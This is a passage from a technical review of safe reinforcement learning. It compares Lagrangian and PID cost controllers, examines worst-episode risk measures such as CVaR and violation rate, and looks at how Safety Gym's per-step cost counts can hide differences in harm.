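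In the toy model, let w be the multiplier that would hold the cost steady, so that x' = x − (λ − w). After one update, the controller can calculate w = λ + x' − x from the old λ and the two costs. If it then sets the multiplier to w plus a tenth of the present excess, the excess shrinks by 10% per update and never overshoots. An integral controller also reaches w eventually, but only by letting the excess accumulate.

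ADRC's weakness is its sensitivity to noise. An error of 3 in a cost estimate passes in full into the estimate of w, whereas a proportional term with a gain of 0.1 passes on only 0.3. A practical ADRC controller therefore has to smooth its estimate, which brings back some of the lag. It also needs a rough figure for how strongly the cost responds to λ, and that response may change during training. A fair test would compare accumulated violation at equal return over a range of settings, as Stooke and colleagues did for PID control.

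### How a swing changes the score

CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues, uses a version of the figure of merit that divides the mean excess by the budget. The run that alternates between 5 and 45 unsafe steps has a mean excess of 10, so it would score 0.4. A run that stayed at 25 would score zero, although both runs have the same average cost.

The cost of the final policy depends on when training stops. If training ends on a 5, the policy is well within budget, and if it ends one update later, the policy is nearly twice over. Under the 2019 ranking rule, that single update drops the run below every policy within budget. Averaging over the last part of training helps only if the window is long enough. For a smooth swing between 5 and 45 with a cycle of 60 updates, the reported cost could lie anywhere in these ranges:

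| Updates averaged | Lowest possible result | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 44.1 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 37.7 |
| 60 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

An average over the last ten updates depends on luck almost as much as a single checkpoint does. The average over a full cycle is stable, but it describes the run, not a policy that a user could put on a robot. Picking one of the saved policies at random before each episode would give an average cost of 25, but about half the episodes would use policies that are over budget.

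Choosing the best checkpoint after training also introduces bias. Suppose ten saved policies all have a true average cost of 27, and each is tested on so few episodes that its estimated cost has a standard error of 3. Each policy has about a 25% chance of appearing to meet a budget of 25, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 95%. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias. Averaging over seeds can also hide a swing, because cost may be at a peak in some runs and at a trough in others.

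Some published tables mix costs measured over different windows. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether an image model can help PPO-Lagrangian avoid collisions in driving simulators. In their race-car results, most costs come from the final epoch, but the cost of 22.5 for one version of their own method, which meets the budget of 25, is an average over the last ten epochs. The final-epoch figures also cover more than one policy, because they include the last 100 episodes, which come from five successive policies at 20 episodes per epoch.

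The choice of window also affected one statistical test. Removing a component that scales the image-based reward raised the final cost from 30.5 to 40.2, with a p-value of 0.30 at the final epoch and 0.10 over the last ten. With three seeds per group, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so neither result establishes an effect.

### PPO-Lagrangian and PID in HASARD and CRAX

HASARD and CRAX compare the ordinary multiplier with the PID version on a larger scale. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained both on all six tasks at three levels, with five seeds each, and averaged the last ten data points. They report that PPO-Lagrangian fluctuated too much to meet the constraint consistently, while the PID version met it consistently and was usually the best method overall.

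The averaged costs are closer than this description suggests. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the apparent budget (50 in three of the tasks and 5 in the others) in 15 of the 18 combinations of task and level. The PID version exceeded it in nine, never by more than 5%. PPO-Lagrangian was usually less than 15% over, but in the hardest version of Remedy Rush its cost was 9.74, nearly twice the budget. "Consistently" is therefore accurate only if a small excess counts as meeting the budget.

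The difference in reward was larger. In four of the tasks, the PID version earned more reward at every level. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at moving targets and has to spare bystanders, the PID version earned 43.3 at the easiest level, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 29.1 at almost the same cost.

In CRAX, however, the strict pass rates that Tomilin and colleagues report favor PPO-Lagrangian over the PID version. With ten seeds and 500 million steps per run, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and the PID version in 19. But the PID version's five failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. With a tolerance of 10%, both methods would have passed in all 24.

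On the easiest level, the PID version accumulated less violation during training than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either method went over budget. In the Humanoid speed-limit task, both exceeded the limit during training but met it at the end, so the final scores don't show these violations. In two other tasks, neither method ever went over budget, and even unconstrained PPO finished within it, so those tasks don't test whether a controller works.

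CRAX also shows that the swings do not depend on one simulator or implementation. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same four-legged speed-limit task in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds in each. In both, the cost oscillated around 25 while the reward levelled off near 3,000. The cost overshot less in CRAX, but the multiplier may not be the reason, since the two versions also differ in contact physics and in the details of PPO.

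How much PID control improves the final policy seems to depend on the rest of the tuning. In CRAX's easiest Push task, with three seeds, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 25.3 and the PID version earned 31.4 under the default settings. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit on how far PPO may change the policy in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards rose to 81.2 and 81.4 at costs of about 25. Lowering the limit raised rewards far more than adding PID control had, and it almost eliminated the gap between the two methods. PID control might still have reduced violations during training, but these figures cover only the end of it.

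A sweep of the ordinary multiplier's step size gives some support to the 2020 finding that fast updates lower the return. A tenfold increase cut the reward from 32.1 to 23.7 in Push and from 56.8 to 40.6 in a task with a robot arm, but only from 34.5 to 34.1 in Goal. The trend is uncertain because the sweep used three seeds and an intermediate step size gave the best result in Push.

### Oscillation, steady overshoot and unfinished training

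A final cost above the budget can have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one it is. The histories of the cost and the multiplier usually distinguish them:

| Problem | Cost | Multiplier | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Crosses the budget repeatedly | Rises and falls a quarter of a cycle later | More damping |
| Steady overshoot | Levels off above the budget | Levels off too low | A working integral term or a higher cap |
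| Unfinished training | Still above the budget at the end | Still rising | More updates or faster ones |

The ordinary update cannot produce a steady overshoot by itself, because λ rises as long as the cost is above the budget. A controller with only a proportional term can let the cost settle above the budget. For example, if holding the cost at a budget of 25 takes a λ of 0.2 and K_P is 0.1, the excess has to stay at 2 to keep the penalty that high, so the cost settles at 27. Stooke and colleagues kept the integral term for this reason. A cap on λ can also cause a steady overshoot if it is too low.

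CRAX's PID settings may cause a mild steady overshoot. They limit the accumulated excess to 1 and multiply it by 0.01, so if the limit works as listed, the integral term can add at most 0.01 to λ, and the proportional term has to supply the rest. In the Goal task, a proportional gain of 1 gave a cost of 28.3, while gains of 10 and 30 both gave 25.1. This is the pattern expected from a steady overshoot, but it did not appear in the Push task, and each figure comes from only three seeds.

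The result of Tetteh and Fleming's race-car experiment looks more like unfinished training. The car has to follow a walled track with 200 barriers, and each step in collision has a cost of 1. One of their PPO-Lagrangian variants kept the ordinary multiplier rule but added a small reward when an image model rated the driving as good. Its cost at the end of training averaged 40.7 against a budget of 25, and all three seeds exceeded the budget.

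Their software updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent ones. The first update therefore moves λ by a fixed amount in the right direction, whatever the size of the excess. In two runs on another driving task, the first excesses were 45 and 150, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 both times. Later steps never exceeded 0.046 at this learning rate. The race-car runs had only 50 updates, and one of the three runs for this variant stopped after 39.

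Another variant, whose multiplier followed almost the same path, ended with an average λ of 1.26. λ could rise by at most 0.046 per update, so it must have risen in more than half of the 50 updates. Both variants were still well over budget at the end, so an ordinary update would have raised λ further. Longer runs might have brought the cost down to 25 or shown the first swing of an oscillation, but 50 updates are too few to tell. The toy model would not complete a single cycle in that time.

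The reward bonus may have pushed the cost higher. PPO-Lagrangian without the bonus, in a closely matched setup, ended at a cost of 20.9, and a PID version ended at 22.8. The first figure comes from two seeds and the second from three, so neither shows that the method reliably meets the budget. None of the tested policies reached even the first of the track's seven goals, and the cost rose almost in step with the distance driven, so a lower cost on this track mostly means that the car moved less.

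## Average cost and the worst episodes

Even if training goes well and the finished policy averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode, any single episode could be very different. The robot might never touch a hazard, or it might spend all 1,000 steps inside one.

### What a mean within budget guarantees

The mean does limit how many episodes can be very bad. If 100 episodes average 25 unsafe steps, they contain 2,500 in total. An episode that costs 100 or more uses up at least 100 of these, so there can be at most 25 such episodes. This is Markov's inequality, which holds for any cost that is never negative:

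P(C ≥ a) ≤ J_c / a

If a policy's mean episode cost is 25, at most a quarter of its episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most one in 40 can have a cost of 1,000. Some policies reach these limits, so they can't be tightened without knowing more about the policy. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 75 episodes and 100 in another 25 has a mean of exactly 25.

Close to the budget, the inequality rules out almost nothing. It allows up to 96% of episodes to cost 26 or more, and a policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest is feasible, with a mean of 24.96. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a two-step task. At each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays still. The limit on the average cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes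 it moves twice and goes over the limit.

A mean cost of 25 per episode does not limit how many episodes contain a contact. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 25 on the probability that an episode's cost is at least 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Every episode might contain 25 unsafe steps, or one episode in 40 might contain 1,000 and the rest none. The mean limits the share of episodes with a contact only when it is below 1. If the mean is 0.5, at most half the episodes can contain a contact, because each of those has a cost of at least 1.

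### The worst tenth of episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures what the mean leaves out. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, where α is the fraction of episodes that count as the worst:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

F⁻¹(u) is the cost at the u-th quantile, so F⁻¹(0.9) separates the 90% of episodes with the lowest costs from the rest. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the calculation averages the ten highest costs to give the worst-decile cost.

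A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in another 10 has a mean cost of 10, well within a budget of 25. Its worst-decile cost, the mean over the worst 10% of episodes, is 100, four times the budget. The policy with a cost of 100 in 25 episodes and 0 in the other 75 has the same worst-decile cost, although its mean is two and a half times as high.

The worst-decile cost is never below the mean. It is at most ten times the mean, because the ten worst episodes cannot cost more than all 100 together. A policy with a mean of 2.5 or less therefore has a worst-decile cost of 25 or less. If the worst-decile cost is within 25, fewer than 10% of episodes exceed 25 and at most 2.5% reach 100. One episode in 100 could still cost 250 if the rest cost nothing.

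### Standard algorithms on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst-decile cost of policies from five standard algorithms. Three are the constrained methods from the 2019 paper, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, and FOCOPS is a simpler alternative to CPO. They tested the policies with the Point robot on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task at both levels and its Button task at level 1.

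They trained each policy for a million steps and then tested it for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. They called a policy tail-safe if its worst-decile cost was no more than 25. The table averages the results over the available training runs:

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
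| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | Goal 1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Goal 1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | Goal 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Goal 2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Goal 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | Button 1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Button 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

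None of the policies is tail-safe, and their worst-decile costs range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine rows also have a mean cost well above 25, so checking the mean would have been enough to reject those policies. The 18.2 therefore shows how bad a failed policy can get, but it is not evidence about policies that pass.

The claim that a mean can hide a costly tail depends on the policies whose mean cost stayed within budget. The only one in the table is CPO on the level 1 Goal task, with a mean cost of 19 across all episodes and 139 in the worst tenth. That tenth accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total cost, and the rest of the episodes average about 6.

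A later experiment in the same paper adds two cases, both on the level 1 Push task. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-decile cost of 204. Because costs are never negative, the worst-decile cost cannot exceed ten times the mean, so the small excess here must come from rounding. Practically all of OQ-SAC's unsafe steps fell in the worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian was nearly as lopsided, with a mean of 8 and a worst-decile cost of 76.

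These cases show that trained policies, like the invented ones, can have a mean cost within budget and still have very high costs in their worst episodes. However, all three policies barely did their task. CPO's return was 2.9, against about 25 for the best methods, and the two Push policies earned roughly zero. The costs are also averages over three training runs, so the mean cost of a single run may have exceeded the budget. The study provides much less evidence about policies that do their task well at an average cost of 25, because none of its navigation policies did so.

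### Stricter training on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the worst-decile cost within 25 by making the constraint stricter. They kept the records of 38 runs with one seed each, 29 on the level 1 Goal task and nine on the Button task. The runs used four approaches:

- Thirteen estimated whether a violation lay ahead, and most of these designs followed the idea behind RESPO or adjusted the penalty from state to state.
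- Four let the policy observe its remaining budget, as Sauté RL does.
- Twelve kept an ordinary estimate of average future cost but set the multiplier from the tail of the last ten training episodes.
- Nine trained a network to predict 32 quantiles of the future cost of each action, and penalised the action according to the highest ones.

With all four approaches, the return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, but the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming ran the full 100-episode test on 17 policies for the Goal task, including an unconstrained one, and none was tail-safe. They repeated two of the approaches in the Button task, where the worst-decile cost was between 200 and 420 and the return was near zero.

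They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that penalising hazards also penalises doing the task. That could explain the lost return, but not why the worst episodes still had such high costs. A robot that stands still on open floor earns nothing and incurs no cost, so even its worst episodes would be safe. Training did not produce even this policy in the runs that ended with almost no return. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these methods did not work as trained, but weak evidence that no useful policy can keep its worst episodes safe.

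One of the four approaches also adjusted its multiplier using a noisy signal, the cost in the worst tenth of ten episodes. That is a single episode, so one unlucky layout can make the multiplier jump.

### Why the speed-limit tasks were easier

The results were very different for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC on these robots, a method that combines two established ideas. While gathering data, it shifts the robot's actions towards ones that might turn out better than expected. When updating the policy, it penalises each action by the average of the highest quantiles of its predicted cost.

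OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a worst-decile cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and zero cost. SAC-Lagrangian, trained for twice as long, had an average return of 3,255 there, but its mean cost was 308 and its worst-decile cost was 597.

When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with a penalty on the predicted mean, the policies for HalfCheetah and Hopper were still tail-safe in every run, so the tail penalty was not the reason for their safety. The average return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Results were similar when they kept the tail penalty and removed the shift in actions instead. They did not remove both at once, and every version used a multiplier fixed separately for each task.

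Ordinary Lagrangian training could also keep the worst episodes safe if it aimed for a lower mean cost. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-decile cost of zero on HalfCheetah and a return of 1,693. With a budget of 5, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had a worst-decile cost of zero on Hopper. Lowering the budget is the simplest remedy, and the arithmetic above supports it, since the worst-decile cost cannot exceed ten times the mean. But each result comes from one seed, and none of the budgets tested made PPO-Lagrangian's worst episodes safe on HalfCheetah.

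Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and successful. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah policy stayed within budget every time and its Walker2d policy 99.5% of the time, both with high returns. In the level 2 Goal task, the safe episodes earned almost no return. In the Button task, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those earned a high return.

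A likely reason is that a running robot faces nearly the same conditions in every episode, so one gait below the speed limit is enough. A navigation policy faces a new layout each time and has to be safe in the crowded ones as well. Tetteh and Fleming partly tested this by changing the number of hazards in the level 1 Goal task, with one seed and a fixed multiplier:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-decile cost |
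|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

More hazards generally raised the cost of the worst episodes, but the policy with two hazards was an exception. It was within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, more than any other policy, yet its worst-decile cost was 116.2. Four of its ten worst episodes were within budget, so the six others must have averaged at least 177 unsafe steps each.

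None of the hazard counts tested gave a safe tail, so the test could not show what makes a tail change from unsafe to safe. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the pattern of costs, because every success was on a speed-limit task and every failure was on a navigation task. They also note that each worst-decile cost is based on ten episodes, that most results come from three seeds, and that they did not test camera images or several constraints at once.

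### Constraining the tail during training

Researchers had been putting the limit on the tail itself for years before this study. The method in Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), changes the part of SAC-Lagrangian that predicts future cost. The original predicts only the mean, Q. WCSAC also predicts the variance, V, and treats the future cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula for the tail:

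CVaR_α ≈ Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The formula adds about 1.75 standard deviations to the mean for the worst tenth and about 0.8 for the worst half. The multiplier then rises when this estimate, rather than the mean, is above the budget.

Yang and colleagues tested it with a Point robot, one fixed hazard and one fixed goal, at a budget of 15. They trained three seeds per method and tested each for 100 episodes:

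| Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst 90% | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst half | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, limit on the worst tenth | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian shows more clearly than any of Tetteh and Fleming's examples how a mean can hide high-cost episodes. Its robot usually reached the goal and its mean cost was within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged more than nine times the budget. The constraint lowered the mean cost from 21.7 to 14.3 but raised the average for the worst tenth from 56.5 to 141.8.

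Only the strictest version of WCSAC brought the worst-decile cost below 15. Its return was the lowest of these five, but the drop was small on this task's scale, where a random policy scored −20.1. Not all of the improvement comes from focusing on the worst outcomes, because the version that limits the average cost of the worst 90% of outcomes, which is almost the same as limiting the mean, also beat SAC-Lagrangian on all three measures.

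Many cost distributions are far from normal. The policy with 90 episodes at 0 and 10 at 100 has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula puts its worst-decile cost at about 63, but the true figure is 100. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) showed this error in a toy game about spies. Each mission brought information and left traces, which counted as cost, and the game dismissed spies early if they found too little. The total cost therefore had two peaks, one for spies who left early and one for the rest. The version of WCSAC that assumed a normal distribution exceeded its cost limit for the worst tenth of episodes, while a new version that learned the quantiles stayed within it.

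They then ran both versions on two Safety Gym tasks, level 1 Goal with Point and level 1 Button with Car. The budget was 25, and the figures come from ten seeds with 100 test episodes each:

| Method | Goal: return | Goal: mean cost | Goal: worst-half cost | Button: return | Button: mean cost | Button: worst-half cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
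| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Normal version, limit on worst half | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile version, limit on mean | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Quantile version, limit on worst half | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

The quantile version was the only method in the table to meet the limit on the worst half in both tasks. In the Goal task, it earned 40% less return with this limit than with a limit on the mean. In the Button task, only the methods that went far over budget earned much return. The quantile version earned very little under either limit, and so did PPO-Lagrangian.

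A limit on the worst half of episodes is weaker than the limit Tetteh and Fleming applied, but the Goal figures also bound the cost of the worst tenth. If all episodes average 20.80 and the worse half averages 22.60, the better half averages 19.0. Every episode in the worse half therefore costs at least 19, so the worst tenth can average at most 37. That is fairly close to the budget, with a return of 9.23. On the successor to the same task, the lowest worst-decile cost among Tetteh and Fleming's five standard algorithms was 110, and their stricter methods stayed above about 130.

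Different training may explain some of this gap. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps, over four times as long as Tetteh and Fleming. Their episodes also varied far less, which is surprising when every layout is new, so the two studies may differ in some way that neither describes. Until someone runs both methods in one setup, we can't conclude that it is impossible to keep the worst episodes safe in navigation tasks.

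The normal version also did poorly in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments. With a fixed multiplier, it was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was −683. On Hopper, its worst-decile cost averaged 180.

WCSAC's multiplier depends on a predicted tail cost, which remains a weakness. If the network underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low and the robot keeps violating the constraint. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) avoids this by setting the multiplier from the costs of finished episodes, while a separate network still predicts the tail for each action. However, as Tetteh and Fleming note, its main benchmark tables report mean costs, which cannot show whether the tail improved.

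A stricter limit does not always reduce reward. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) introduced SDAC, the algorithm that did well against PPO-Lagrangian in *Safe CoR*. On the Button task with Car, SDAC with a limit on the worst quarter of outcomes had the fewest violations and the highest reward of all the methods compared, although it did not meet the constraint.

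### How often and by how much

CVaR measures the average cost of the worst episodes, but not how many episodes went over budget. The violation rate measures this directly, as the share of episodes whose cost C exceeds the budget d. The excess cost is the average of max(0, C − d) over all episodes, so an episode within budget adds zero. It equals the violation rate times the average overshoot of the episodes that went over.

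Five invented policies, each with 100 episodes and a budget of 25, show how the measures differ:

| Episode costs | Mean | Worst-decile cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 at 0, 96 at 26 | 24.96 | 26 | 96% | 0.96 |
| 75 at 0, 25 at 100 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 18.75 |
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 99 at 0, 1 at 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1% | 9.75 |

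The last two policies have the same mean and the same worst-decile cost, but one goes over budget ten times as often. The policy with 96 episodes at a cost of 26 has by far the highest violation rate, although it never exceeds the budget by more than one step.

Excess cost resembles Stooke and colleagues' figure of merit, but it averages the amount over budget in each episode, so episodes under budget cannot offset those over it. All five policies in the table would score zero on the figure of merit.

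Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found real cases where the measures disagree. They study policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task without any further training, by taking the record of their earlier episodes as input. The baseline, Safe AD, imitates a teacher that watches its budget. Their own method, A-Lag, also makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and adjusts the strength of this penalty after each episode with a Lagrange multiplier. They trained three seeds and gave each trial its own budget, which in the two speed-limit tasks was between 0 and 15:

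| Task and method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 3.70 | 12.3% | 2.46 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 3.59 | 15.8% | 1.99 | 13 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 5.55 | 35.6% | 2.17 | 6 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 2.23 | 12 |

On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often. It went over by less each time, so its excess cost was also lower. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so their excess costs were almost equal.

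The HalfCheetah result helps illustrate the measures, but it is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The difference in mean cost is small, it appeared in only two of the three seeds, and its 95% interval includes zero. A-Lag's penalty also does not seem to have caused the extra violations. With the multiplier held at zero, the same network had a violation rate of 18.2%, and the penalty reduced it to 15.8%.

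The mean cost is also less useful when budgets vary between episodes than it is in Safety Gym. An episode that costs 10 is within a budget of 15 but over a budget of 5, so the average cost cannot show how many episodes stayed within their budgets. A fixed budget of 25 avoids this problem, but the disagreement between frequency and size remains.

### The case for the mean

The algorithms in most of these tests were designed to control the mean cost. PPO-Lagrangian gives two policies with the same J_c the same penalty, no matter how their episodes differ. A bad tail may therefore mean that the designer wrote the wrong constraint rather than that the algorithm failed. Tetteh and Fleming also reuse 25 as the limit for the worst tenth of episodes, which is much stricter than the original requirement. Someone who chose 25 as an acceptable average might accept 60 in a bad episode.

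The mean is also easier to measure than the worst-decile cost. Suppose each episode has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. Over 100 test episodes, the standard error is 3 for the estimated mean and about 17 for the estimated worst-decile cost. The worst-decile estimate also averages about 88 instead of the true 100, because some tests include fewer than ten bad episodes. Reducing its standard error to 3 would take roughly 30 times as many episodes. Yang and colleagues likewise say that estimating CVaR by sampling long episodes is excessively demanding, which is why WCSAC predicts it with a network.

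Measures of the tail depend on how steps are divided into episodes. If the same robot ran for 2,000 steps at a time, as two of these episodes back to back, the budget would double to 50 and the robot's mean cost would double to 20, still 40% of the budget. But its worst-decile cost would be 110, or 2.2 times the budget instead of 4 times, although the robot behaves as before.

For some kinds of harm, the mean is the right measure. If each unsafe step wears a gripper slightly or wastes a little material, the damage over 1,000 episodes is 1,000 times the average per episode, however the steps are spread. The policy with a cost of 25 in every episode would wear out as many grippers as the one with a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes and 0 in the rest. But if a gripper breaks after 60 unsafe steps in one episode and is fully repaired between episodes, the first policy never breaks it and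 the second breaks it in a quarter of its episodes.

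## Why equal counts can mean unequal danger

Two episodes with the same total cost can carry different risks, because they can differ in how long each contact lasted, how hard it was and what the robot touched. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of costs typically carry equal risk, which assumes that unsafe steps are in general about equally harmful. Adding up the wear on a gripper works because every unsafe step does the same damage.

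The assumption that equal counts mean equal danger is most plausible when all hazards are alike and harm grows in proportion to the time spent inside them. For instance, a robot in a weak radiation field absorbs about the same dose in one visit of 25 steps as in 25 visits of one step.

Equal counts can also mean roughly equal harm when contacts differ in severity, if there are enough of them. If the harm from each contact varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the total harm from 25 contacts has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. For 10,000 contacts, the figure is 1%. Ray and colleagues made their argument about whole training runs, which can contain hundreds of thousands of unsafe steps. Two such runs with the same count and the same mix of contacts should do about the same harm. But if one algorithm's contacts are consistently worse than another's, it will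 do more harm on average at the same count.

### Four ways to spend 25 steps

Suppose first that one robot stays in a hazard for 25 steps in a row, while another grazes the same hazard 25 times for one step each. Which is worse depends on how the hazard does its damage:

| How the damage arises | One stay of 25 steps | 25 stays of one step |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the time inside | 25 units | 25 units |
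| With the square of the length of each stay | 625 units | 25 units |
| Only after ten steps in a row | Damage | No damage |
| With a 2% chance at each entry | 2% chance | 40% chance |

A hot surface probably matches the second or third row, and the top of a staircase the fourth. The episode total is 25 in every case, but the per-step costs differ, because one robot's record has 25 ones in a row and the other's has zeros between its ones.

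An indicator cost doesn't measure how far inside a hazard a robot is, so a robot that spends 25 steps just inside the rim has the same cost record as one that spends 25 steps at the centre. If the hazard's radius is 0.2, the robot at the centre has to travel 0.2 to get out, while the one near the rim may need to travel only 0.01. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record their positions.

Moving faster can even lower the count. A robot that moves 0.016 per step takes 25 steps to cross a hazard 0.4 wide, and about half as many at twice the speed. A total of 25 could therefore come from one slow crossing or two fast ones. Crossing quickly is safer if the hazard represents a fire, but more dangerous if it represents a wet floor or a crowd.

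For solid objects, Safety Gym can measure speed but discards it by default. *CAL*, published by the GitHub user zifanwu (2024), includes a training method and a modified copy of the Safety Gym code. The copy's default settings put the cost of touching a vase at 1 per step, plus 1 for every metre per second at which the vase moves. A step in which the robot nudges a vase at 0.1 metres per second would cost 1.1, and one in which it knocks the vase away at 2 metres per second would cost 3, but both would cost 1 with the indicator switched on.

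The separate costs for each kind of contact do not reflect speed either. According to Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to another software library, the benchmark tasks reduce every positive cost to 1. A hard blow may still add to the count indirectly, because a vase that keeps sliding probably incurs a cost on each step until it has almost stopped. By default, there is no separate cost for how far the robot moves the vase.

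The last difference is what the robot touches. In zifanwu's copy, touching a vase and touching a gremlin both cost 1 by default, and the two objects have the same size and density. Ray and colleagues chose the elements because they move differently and so pose different problems for the robot, not because they represent different amounts of harm. If a gremlin represents a child, 25 steps of contact with it are clearly worse than 25 steps of contact with a vase. The combined indicator is the same in both cases, but the separate costs differ because vases and gremlins have their own entries.

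No benchmark task attaches costs to both vases and gremlins, so the problem arises mainly when researchers compare or average tasks. In the reference scores included with the code, unconstrained PPO with the Point robot averaged 197 unsafe steps per episode on the level 2 Goal task, which has hazards and vases, and 163 on the level 2 Button task, which has hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. The Goal policy has the higher count, but if gremlins stood for people, the Button policy could easily be more dangerous, depending on how many of its 163 unsafe steps involved a gremlin.

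### Steps and seconds

In zifanwu's copy, each time step covers ten steps of the physics simulation. A budget of 25 time steps therefore covers 250 of the 10,000 physics steps in a full episode. If each physics step lasts two milliseconds, MuJoCo's default, the budget is half a second in a 20-second episode.

The figure in seconds is provisional, because the file that describes a robot can set a different physics step. With a four-millisecond step, the budget would be one second out of 40. The copy also follows a version of Safety Gym that other researchers modified to speed up training.

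Half a second is a long time for a collision but a short time for most other kinds of exposure. A hard impact could last only one or two time steps, while a robot leaning gently against a pillar for half a second would use up the whole budget.

### Measuring the longest stay

A measure of duration needs only the cost of each step, which Safety Gym already supplies. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose one called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It takes three calculations:

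1. For each training episode, divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes collected between policy updates, keep the largest of these shares.
3. Average the results over the batches.

Two paths can have similar total costs even if the longest run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. In 50-step episodes, these runs take up 0.16 and 0.06 of the episode. A batch containing both paths scores 0.16, the larger share. If the next batch scores 0.06, the EMCC over the two batches is their average, 0.11.

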